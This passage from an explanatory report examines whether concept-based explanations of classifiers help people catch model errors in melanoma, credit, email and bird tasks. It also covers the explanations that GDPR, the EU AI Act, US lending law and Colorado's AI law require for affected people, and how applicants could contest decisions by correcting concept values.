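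Bogani and colleagues report one significant advantage over showing only the answer. About a third of the people who could change the sparrow concepts never did so. Without them, that group's average accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 79% for the answer-only group (p = 0.049). But excluding them undoes the random assignment. The people who changed the concepts may have been more careful to begin with, and the researchers could not remove equally passive people from the answer-only group.

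Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because leaving out the passive participants in the email experiment made no difference. Their point is fair but not decisive, since careful people may have had more to gain with unfamiliar birds than with emails, which they read every day.

People were more likely to change a concept when the model had got it wrong. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. The gap was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, probably because it is harder to judge whether an email applies time pressure than whether a bird has a striped chest. Changing a concept was associated with better decisions only for the birds, where people were right 88% of the time when they changed one and 79% when they did not.

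Average trust was about the same whether people saw the concepts or only the answer, although the concepts had increased trust among the clinicians. The people who changed concepts were less likely than the answer-only group to say that the model would do better than a novice, which is reasonable given that they had found several mistakes in its concepts.

### Blackjack players and skin specialists

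*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models with 104 blackjack players and 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology. The players, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games, the first without a model. In the other games, a model suggested a move based on a picture of the cards. Some players also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their hand. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score.

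The study used an accurate model that chose the right move 98.9% of the time and a weaker one that did so 81.3% of the time. The results section reports 99.8% and 96.4% instead, but those are the models' accuracies in detecting concepts. The table shows the players' average accuracy.

| | Suggested move only | Suggested move and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Weaker model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

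Concepts therefore seemed to help with both models, and the researchers report a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.042). But they used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether concepts help. The usual two-tailed test also checks for harm and would double the p-value to 0.084, above the conventional limit of 0.05. Each group had only 13 players, so a few unusually good ones could have produced the difference.

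Other players could change the concepts with sliders. Of the 52 who had this option, 23 used it, and those 23 were not significantly more accurate than the 29 who did not. Furby and colleagues also found that players agreed with the model more often after changing concepts, but that accuracy improved only with the weaker model. They conclude that changing concepts can lead people to trust a model too much.

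The conclusion is plausible, because a player can change a correct concept to a wrong one and then follow the new suggestion, but the evidence is weak. The reported averages imply that players changed concepts on only about 60 moves in the whole experiment. The higher agreement applies to those moves, whereas the accuracy figures cover every move. Unchanged overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that players were wrong to follow the model after changing a concept.

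The 12 clinicians each diagnosed ten photographs as either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All saw the model's diagnosis and concepts and could change the concepts, and half also saw saliency maps. Those with the maps were right 81.7% of the time, and those without them 75.0%. Each group made 60 diagnoses, so the difference is only four.

The model was right about 70% of these photographs. Clinicians agreed with its diagnosis 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone and 66% when they changed one. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. But the disagreement could equally have come first, since a clinician who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change a concept. As Bogani and colleagues point out, no clinician worked without the model or saw its diagnosis without concepts,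 so the experiment can't show whether concepts helped at all.

Bogani and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Das and colleagues (2023), in which concept explanations helped people improve at two games. This experiment was also small, with 15 people per condition, and it measured how well they played afterwards without support. It therefore shows that concepts may be useful for teaching, but it doesn't show that they help people judge a model's output.

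### How many concepts people can use

A busy dermatologist can't check dozens of concepts for every mole. According to Furby and colleagues, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts, even when the model uses more. This stated preference doesn't show that people can make good use of 32 concepts.

The decision experiments used fewer concepts. Furby and colleagues gave the skin specialists 22 concepts in a scrollable list. Bogani and colleagues used six, three supporting each answer, to keep mental effort low. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists saw only the explanation the classifier was most confident about.

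None of these experiments varied only the number of concepts. Comparing the two melanoma studies suggests that a short list of reliable signs works better than a long list with doubtful ones, but the studies also used different classifiers and tasks.

A short list can also hide the reason for an error. If a model uses 40 concepts and the screen shows six, the reason may be among the other 34. One solution is to show the few concepts that contributed most to the output for this case and let the doctor open the full list when something looks wrong. But many participants never used the controls they had, so a hospital shouldn't assume that doctors would open the list.

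### Similar examples instead of named concepts

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) compared three kinds of explanation in a simulated mushroom hunt, where eating the wrong mushroom could be fatal. Participants saw a model's classification of a mushroom with a saliency map, photographs of the most similar known mushrooms, or named concepts. The photographs generally improved decisions more than the saliency maps or the concepts did.

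The concepts in this experiment came from network dissection, the unit-naming method whose names changed so much when Ramaswamy and colleagues used different labelled photographs. The result may therefore apply more to this way of naming concepts than to concepts in general.

Similar photographs are also easier to use without training. A mushroom picker can compare the cap in her hand with one in a photograph, but she may not know which species a named feature indicates. Explanations of all kinds worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or accept a right one, and their effects varied from mushroom to mushroom.

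*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the JKU VDS Lab's overview of its work, describes three mushroom studies and concludes that visual explanations can make trust more appropriate and improve decisions. This is encouraging for photographs and heat maps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of named concepts.

A system could combine the two by showing a named sign next to a photograph of a confirmed case. A dermatologist unsure what "thick branched lines" look like could then compare the photograph with her patient's lesion. None of these experiments tested that combination.

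### Do concepts help people catch errors?

The table lists the experiments that compared showing people only a model's output with showing them the output and its concepts. It excludes groups that could change the concepts.

| Experiment | Output only | Output and concepts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 116 clinicians | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 |
| Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists with eye tracking | 79.9% | 82.7% | +2.8 |
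| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 81% | 83% | +2 |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 79% | 82% | +3 |
| Furby and colleagues, accurate blackjack model | 84.6% | 91.0% | +6.4 |
| Furby and colleagues, weaker blackjack model | 78.1% | 81.4% | +3.3 |

All the differences are positive, which would be somewhat surprising if concepts had no effect. But they are small, and the largest comes from the smallest groups. The plain output seems to matter more. In the first melanoma study and in both experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw it were 5 or 6 points more accurate than people working alone.

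A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people caught more errors. The accurate blackjack model was wrong on only about one move in a hundred, so catching its errors can't explain a gain of 6.4 points. If the gain is real, the concepts must have made players more willing to follow good suggestions. That willingness is useful when the model is accurate but could do harm when it is bad.

The verification account predicts that concepts help people catch errors when the concepts are easy to check. The sparrow results seem to support this. People were better at correcting concepts about birds than about emails, and those who did so made better decisions. Bogani and colleagues therefore recommend using concepts that are as objective as possible, for tasks where people feel unsure of the answer.

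When the model was wrong, however, concepts brought a significant improvement only with the emails, even though the email concepts were harder to judge than the sparrow concepts. People who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time on misclassified emails, and people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time. The reported averages imply that people judged roughly half of the misclassified sparrows correctly, whether or not they saw the concepts.

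Changing concepts in the model was associated with better decisions for birds but not for emails, possibly because people need to know what a concept implies as well as whether it is present. Most people have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like, so they can notice when a model's reasons don't support its answer. Someone who has never studied sparrows can see that a bird has a striped chest without knowing which species that suggests. She could find out by changing the concept in the model and seeing whether the answer changes. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

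Doctors know what clinical signs imply, so by this reasoning they should benefit even from concepts they can't change. Yet the clinicians in the first melanoma study were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw the signs. They often disagreed about the signs, which would have made errors hard to spot. The verification account may therefore hold only when people can agree on whether a concept is present and know what it implies.

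People may also find errors easier to anticipate when the errors follow a simple rule, as the tests of CRAFT suggested. But the participants in those tests saw many of the model's outputs before making predictions. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has less chance to notice a pattern in the errors, even if an auditor could find it easily.

### Testing the model instead of explaining each output

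If explanations add so little, a hospital might do better to spend its money on testing. According to Chanda and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that thorough validation can address doubts about a model's reliability without the problems that explanations bring. Internal validation measures accuracy on cases that the developers held back from training, while external validation uses cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

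One of those problems is confirmation bias. A doctor can't read her own beliefs into an error rate from a large test, and the rate directly measures how often the model is wrong, which is what matters to patients.

Chanda and colleagues agree that validation is necessary but argue that justified trust also requires reasons. They expected a classifier that names and locates the signs to improve diagnoses and ultimately help patients.

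Their own data support only part of this reply. When shown the signs, clinicians became more confident but not significantly more accurate. The later study found better diagnoses, but its phases ran in a fixed order, so the cause is uncertain. The reply depends most on explanations making doctors better at rejecting the classifier's errors, and neither study showed this.

In the eye-tracking study, validation also revealed a weakness that a dermatologist could have missed even after reading hundreds of sensible explanations. The improved classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on held-back photographs from the same collection as its training data, but only 76.9% on photographs from a clinic that contributed no training cases. An ordinary network without explanations fell from 83.6% to 77.1%, so the explainable classifier's advantage disappeared at the new clinic.

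External validation can't show a doctor which of today's outputs are wrong. A certainty score might help her spot them, and so might an explanation that names a sign she can't find on the skin. The better policy is therefore to require external validation for every model, and to add explanations only if they help people decide better than the output alone does.

### How few studies measured real decisions

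The dermatologists in both melanoma studies looked at photographs of lesions that doctors had already diagnosed. They couldn't examine the patient or ask how long the mole had been growing, and nobody's treatment depended on their answers. In the eye-tracking study, half the lesions were melanomas, whereas most moles in an ordinary clinic are harmless. The researchers call for studies in real clinics before anyone concludes that explanations improve melanoma diagnosis.

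Studies that compare people's decisions with and without a model's help are rare, even when the model gives no explanation. Allen and colleagues looked at papers on AI tools for diagnosing melanoma and found that only 3 of 37 from 2019, and 3 of 93 from 2023, tested dermatologists both with and without the tool. They found three more by following references. Dermatologists were more accurate with AI support in all nine studies, but eight used past cases. The ninth, the trial of Moleanalyzer pro, tested the program's assessment, not a concept explanation.

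Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Only six included concepts, while 37 used importance scores. About two thirds of all the studies had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers judged 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because so few clinicians took part.

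Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 were classified as positive, but some of the benefit came from the model's output. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The explanation added only 0.8 of the 6 points, and that gain was not statistically significant. A hospital that compared its doctors' accuracy before and after buying an explainable model might credit the explanations with all 6 points.

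Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies in which explanations helped included measures against over-reliance, such as presenting arguments for opposing diagnoses. Clinicians often said that explanations were clear and useful, but a hospital can learn little from this about what clinicians do when the model is wrong.

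The review found one real-time test during patient care, in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions with saliency maps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was accurate. In the largest concept study that the reviewers rated at low risk of bias, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used concept-based explanations of ultrasound scans and found the outlines of relevant structures useful in 72.4% of cases. This suggests that clinicians may adopt such explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations improve their decisions.

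None of these concept experiments included loan officers or recruiters. Cau and Spano ran controlled studies of loan approval and job-candidate screening in *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit All*, but they compared explanations based on single features with explanations of the whole model, and neither kind used named concepts. The email experiment comes closest to fraud detection, but its participants were members of the public who risked only a £5 bonus. The evidence for showing loan officers a concept such as an applicant's "debt burden" therefore comes from experiments on other subjects, such as moles, sparrows and card games.

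## What explanation is owed to a person affected by the decision?

A refused loan applicant gets a letter and never sees the loan officer's screen. The bank's legal duties largely determine what the letter contains. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. American lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Colorado has passed a broader law.

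| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated ones with serious effects | An explanation and a right to contest | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on certain high-risk systems, even if a person takes them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear before December 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | Specific principal reasons | In force |
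| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Those that an automated output materially influences | The system's role, correction of data, human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a bank to use importance scores or concepts. Whether either would satisfy them depends on how courts and regulators interpret their general wording, part of which the EU's highest court has now interpreted in detail.

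### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) calls the customer CK and describes her long struggle to find out why.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The firm went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. This information indicated that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

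In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had already told her enough. CK challenged this before a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert listed:

- the data about her behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
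- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest.

The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

### What the Court of Justice requires

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

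Reading these provisions together, the Court held that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. CK was therefore entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. However complex the system was, the explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the firm had used.

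Giving the person an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's formula alone would therefore have been insufficient. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand *how* a company used their data as well as which data it used. The press release isn't binding, and the judgment doesn't put it quite that way.

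The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, the firm had to explain the difference. The Court did not discuss explanation methods that only approximate a model, but a bank that cites a factor its model did not use has not really described what it applied.

The Court's answer on trade secrets matters because CK could not have tested the firm's model herself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A court that has this information can at least compare it with what the company told the customer. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.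 Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service firms about the judgment.

All this applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The rule probably doesn't cover a loan officer who seriously weighs the score against other evidence, or a dermatologist who examines the mole herself.

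### Why importance scores fall short

Suppose the bank with the toy credit model refuses anyone above 32 risk points. The applicant from that example has 50 points, with Shapley values of 20 for her repayments (50% of her income) and 15 for her three missed payments. If the bank sent her a letter with these two scores, she would learn which data it used.

It could also mislead her. She might subtract 15 from 50 and conclude that with an average payment record (one missed payment), she would have had 35 points and still been refused. But running the model with one missed payment gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 × 1 = 30 points, and the bank would have lent her the money. Bilodeau and colleagues warned against this use of Shapley values.

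The Court suggested a better explanation, saying that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The bank in the example could do this without importance scores, by writing that it would have approved the loan with one missed payment instead of three, or with repayments of at most 32% of her income.

This kind of statement is easy to understand, but it can leave out most of the data. A bank that uses twenty columns could truthfully describe changes to two of them and never mention the other eighteen. The Court said the Vienna court might accept such a statement, but it still required the company to make clear which data it used. The safest letter would therefore include the statement and also identify the data.

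When a decision is based on images, telling the affected person which data was used is easy but explains little. If software scores job applicants from video interviews, a rejected applicant learns very little from a letter saying that the software used her video. A saliency map over her face wouldn't tell her much more. A concept such as "long pauses before answering" would give her an idea of the principle behind her score, provided the software actually used that concept.

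### How a readable concept can hide the data

When a model uses tabular data, a concept such as "unstable finances" is easier to understand than a list of columns. But a bank's letter containing only that phrase doesn't tell the applicant which data the bank used.

Suppose a model computes "unstable finances" by counting the months an applicant was overdrawn last year and the employers and addresses she had in the last three years, then dividing the total by ten.

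| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Months overdrawn | 6 | 0 |
| Employers | 1 | 4 |
| Addresses | 1 | 4 |
| Unstable finances | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the bank reports only the concept, both applicants get the same letter. Applicant A was overdrawn for half the year and may find the phrase fair. Applicant B, a junior doctor who changes hospitals every few months, has never been overdrawn. She might reasonably object that she moves because of her training, not her finances. She might also point out that two of the four addresses are the same flat spelled differently. She can't make either objection unless she knows that the bank counted employers and addresses.

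The concept alone therefore fails the Court's test, even though it meets the demand for a concise and intelligible explanation better than twenty importance scores would. Its value for a particular applicant may also be personal data. The Court of Justice treated Dun & Bradstreet's credit profile of CK as something she could ask to see, and the same reasoning would probably cover the 0.8 that a bank's model assigns to Applicant B.

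The bank can't tell from the concept's name which data to disclose. In a concept bottleneck model, the part that predicts "unstable finances" may receive every column, including the applicant's postcode. If postcode helps predict default, information about it can leak into the concept's value. A letter that lists only overdrafts, employers and addresses would then misdescribe how the bank made its decision. The bank has to list the predictor's inputs and test which ones affect the concept's value.

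The bank can still use the concept as a heading. Under "unstable finances", the letter could give Applicant B's figures for overdrafts, employers and addresses, then state which different figures would have led to approval. The credit model by Chen and colleagues already groups its inputs into subscales that could serve as headings. For a model with hundreds of columns, such headings may be the only way to name all the data without overwhelming the reader.

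### When a person takes the final decision

The AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside the GDPR because a person makes them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and credit assessment. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the organisation that used the output owes the explanation, not the company that built the model. A bank that buys a credit model therefore has to get enough information from the seller to explain its refusals.

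Article 86's "main elements" requirement is looser than the Court's rule on disclosing which data a company used. A bank could plausibly argue that "debt burden" is a main element and that it need not list the data columns behind it. A letter that cited only "debt burden" might then satisfy Article 86 but not the GDPR.

A patient may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A melanoma classifier is more likely to count as high-risk under a separate rule, because it is part of a medical device.

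It is also unclear when people can start using the right. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone started to apply on 2 August 2026.

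On that basis, a refused applicant could already ask for an explanation. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them are among those postponed. A bank could argue that none of its systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit assessment and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. Both arguments are reasonable, so for now she has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated.

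Articles 13 and 14, which are among the postponed rules, concern the decision-maker. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can override the system and who remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A concept explanation could help meet Article 13 but make Article 14 harder to meet if it raises people's confidence without helping them catch errors, as in Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study.

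### Reason codes in American lending

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The lender can't just tell her that she missed the required score.

Lenders usually explain a credit denial by picking from a list of short standard phrases called reason codes. The sample form in Regulation B includes "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "temporary or irregular employment". The first refers to the concept of debt burden. American credit law therefore already accepts explanations based on concepts, but the reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used.

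The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives an applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Shapley values suit the first approach, but another method might rank the factors differently. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different principal reasons, both defensible.

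The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender may not use a model that is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In circular 2023-03 (2023), it concluded that a lender may not tick a reason on the sample form unless it specifically and accurately identifies the real one. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what she bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too general, which is also the objection to "unstable finances".

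Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the agency withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents affected by the same decision. The circulars only interpreted the law, so the duty to give specific principal reasons remains. An applicant can still object to a vague reason, but she can no longer cite the circulars as support.

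### Colorado's draft rules ask for both

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers decisions about credit, jobs, housing, health care and several other services if an automated output "materially influences" them, so a company can't avoid the law just by having an employee sign off on each decision.

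After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. People can also ask to correct wrong data and have a human review the outcome. The version of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) that the Senate amended on 6 May defined the reviewer as someone who has the authority to override the decision, does not default to the system's output, and has enough information to understand the principal factors behind it. That version let companies withhold trade secrets if they told the person they were doing so. It did not require companies to submit the secret to a regulator or court first, which the Court of Justice does require.

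National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* reports that the state's August draft rules were more detailed, requiring the principal reasons "with specificity" and without overly broad or vague language. A company that could not accurately explain those reasons would not comply, which would push companies to choose models they can explain.

The next draft, of 6 October, addressed the problem of concepts that hide data. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, it required companies to disclose any score or inference they had used, along with the underlying data. "Unstable finances" is such an inference, so Applicant B would learn both that the bank considered her finances unstable and that it had counted her employers and addresses.

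The Colorado Department of Law adopted final AI rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that companies must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, but need specific evidence to refuse it on that ground. Lenders can use their federal notices to meet the disclosure duty if those notices also contain what the state requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order restricts its enforcement while a legal challenge continues.

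## How could a person contest a decision by correcting a concept?

A right to human review is of little use to a refused applicant who doesn't know what to tell the reviewer. If the bank discloses its concepts, their values and weights, she can raise four kinds of objection. She can prove some with a bank statement, but others depend on records that only the bank holds.

### Four grounds for a challenge

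Take a bank whose model rates each applicant from 0 to 1 on three concepts and combines them like this:

$$\text{score}=0.5+2\times\text{reliability}-3\times\text{debt burden}+1\times\text{stability}$$

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of repayment. The bank lends if the probability is at least 0.5, which requires a score of zero or more. One applicant has values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Her score is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2.4 + 0.6 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.33, so the bank refuses her.

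| Ground | Example | What she can show alone | What takes evidence from many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value is wrong | The bank counted a loan twice | The loan statement | Whether other applicants have the same problem |
| A concept should not count | "Stability" penalises people who move for work | Why she moved, or a law against using it | Whether it predicts repayment, or marks down a whole group |
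| A concept is missing | Her sister has guaranteed the loan | The signed guarantee | How much a guarantee lowers the risk of default |
| The weighting is unjustified | Debt burden has three times the weight of stability | Very little | Past applicants' repayment records |

The only objection she can usually settle by herself is that a value is wrong. If she persuaded the bank to ignore stability, her score would fall to −1.3, because her 0.6 for stability was raising it. If debt burden had a weight of 2 instead of 3, her score would be 0.1 and she would get the loan. She can calculate that herself, but she can't show that 2 is the better weight, whereas an auditor with access to the bank's records could.

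A person can't correct a concept that the model lacks. If the model has no concept for a guarantee, for example, even perfect proof of one can't change its output, so a human reviewer has to weigh that proof outside the model.

### One loan, counted twice

The applicant earns €3,000 a month and has one loan, which costs her €1,200 a month. Her debt burden should be 0.4, but the bank's records list the loan twice, which makes it 0.8. She sends in her loan statement, and the reviewer corrects the value without any argument about how the model works. Her score rises to 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.62, and the bank approves her application.

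Now suppose the bank uses the columns behind debt burden directly and sends her an importance score for each column, equal to its weight times its value.

| Column | Value used | Score | True value | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly repayments | €2,400 | −1.30 | €1,200 | −0.65 |
| Total balance | €60,000 | −0.70 | €30,000 | −0.35 |
| Open loans | 2 | −0.40 | 1 | −0.20 |

If the letter contains only the scores, she can't find the mistake. If it also contains the values, she may find it faster than she would from "debt burden: 0.8", because she knows she doesn't have two loans. But someone then has to correct every column the mistake affects. A clerk who corrects only the monthly repayments raises her score to −0.05, and the bank still refuses her. She needs both the concept, which shows her that debt decided the case and gives the reviewer one number to correct, and the columns,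 which help her prove the mistake.

*Measuring What Matters* distinguishes replacing a concept value from editing the input it came from. The bank should do both here, because the part of the model that estimates stability may also use the number of open loans. If the duplicate stays in her file, it will also count against her next time.

### How much simulated corrections help

Most research on corrections has used software instead of people to make them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, to grade arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 3. The researchers replaced the model's concept values, one concept at a time, with those that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts reduced the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

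Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so correct concepts should lead to a nearly correct grade. No list of concepts determines so directly whether somebody will repay a loan. The software also never misread an X-ray. The researchers suggest that a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone, but say confirming this would take careful studies with people.

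How developers train the model also affects how well it responds to corrections. The version whose second part learned from true concept values had a slightly higher error than the others before any corrections (0.435 against 0.418), but the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. A bank that compares models only on their accuracy before corrections could therefore choose one that is less accurate after its concepts are corrected in response to a complaint.

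*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar test on ImageNet photographs. Adjusting the concepts according to their labels fixed 41% of the wrong predictions and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong, so accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. Most people who correct a concept in such a model would benefit or see no change, but a few would lose a correct result.

### Which concept to check first

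A reviewer with a hundred concepts and ten minutes per case has to choose which concepts to check and correct. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several rules for choosing, using bird photographs with 112 concepts. Halving the model's error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the researchers started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. On photographs of skin disease, the best rule was to start with the concept whose correction was expected to change the output most, though its advantage over random order was smaller.

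The two rules can disagree, as they do for the melanoma classifier from earlier, which multiplies three signs by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Sign | Predicted value | Weight | Expected change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black dots | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Grey patterns | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| Thick branched lines | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.048 |

If the values are probabilities, the dots have a 90% chance of being real, and correcting the value to 1 would then add 0.06 to the score. If they aren't real, which has a 10% chance, correcting the value to 0 would subtract 0.54. The expected size of the change is therefore 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.108. The classifier is least certain about the branched lines, but checking them can hardly affect the result. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for checking uncertain concepts first, but it assumes that all concepts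 have about the same weight, and here one has six times the weight of another.

*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that emergency room staff can correct only a few concepts. For simple models, it ranks concepts by weight times predicted value. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead fix one order for all cases before training. They put informative concepts early and move back those that repeat an earlier one, so a reviewer who has checked "red breast" doesn't spend time on "red chest". They prove that the number of checks can grow very slowly as the concept list gets longer, but only if the need for further checks falls quickly from one level of the list to the next. If each level doubles the number of concepts, that need has to halve each time. On bird photographs, they estimated that it fell by less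 than 4%.

These rules are designed for reviewers who don't yet know what is wrong, but the applicant already knows. Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to errors like hers. A duplicate record doesn't make the model uncertain, so a reviewer who checks only the values the model is uncertain about would never look at her debt burden.

### Why a true correction can fail

Sometimes the refusal stands for a good reason. If the applicant had disputed her stability instead and proved it should be 1, her score would have risen only to −0.3. The bank could accept the correction and still refuse her because of her debts.

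In other cases the model is at fault. *Measuring What Matters* tests such a case with pictures of invented robots, which belong to one of two types according to a rule the researchers wrote. In the test, 40% of the robots had a kind of foot that was absent from the training data, and the model had no concept for it. After the researchers corrected every concept the model had, it classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With a complete list of concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%. An applicant whose circumstances are missing from the bank's list faces the same problem, because correcting the listed concepts doesn't add the missing ones.

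Developers can also switch off a concept by accident. For the robots, the researchers required the weight for "has knees" to be zero or more, which a developer might find sensible. The true weight was negative, so the model's weight ended up at zero. The model's accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, which few people would worry about. But correcting all the concepts now improved its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 before. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, a model can also respond weakly to corrections because it gets its answer by a route that bypasses the concepts.

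A true correction can even make the output worse. The researchers tested a "label-free" concept bottleneck model, which needs no human-labelled concepts, on robot concepts that software had labelled. When they replaced all its predicted concept values with the true ones, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%. They traced the drop to leakage, meaning that the model had relied on extra information in its unrounded concept values, which any correction removed. When they rounded those values to yes or no, which changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, accuracy fell by a similar amount.

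*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports two more causes in how people prepare data. One is the common practice of recording a concept as absent when it isn't visible, such as the wing colour of a bird whose wings are hidden. The researchers "corrected" only photographs in which the model already had every concept right, so the output should have stayed the same, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A bank would make the same mistake if it recorded a missing payslip as no income.

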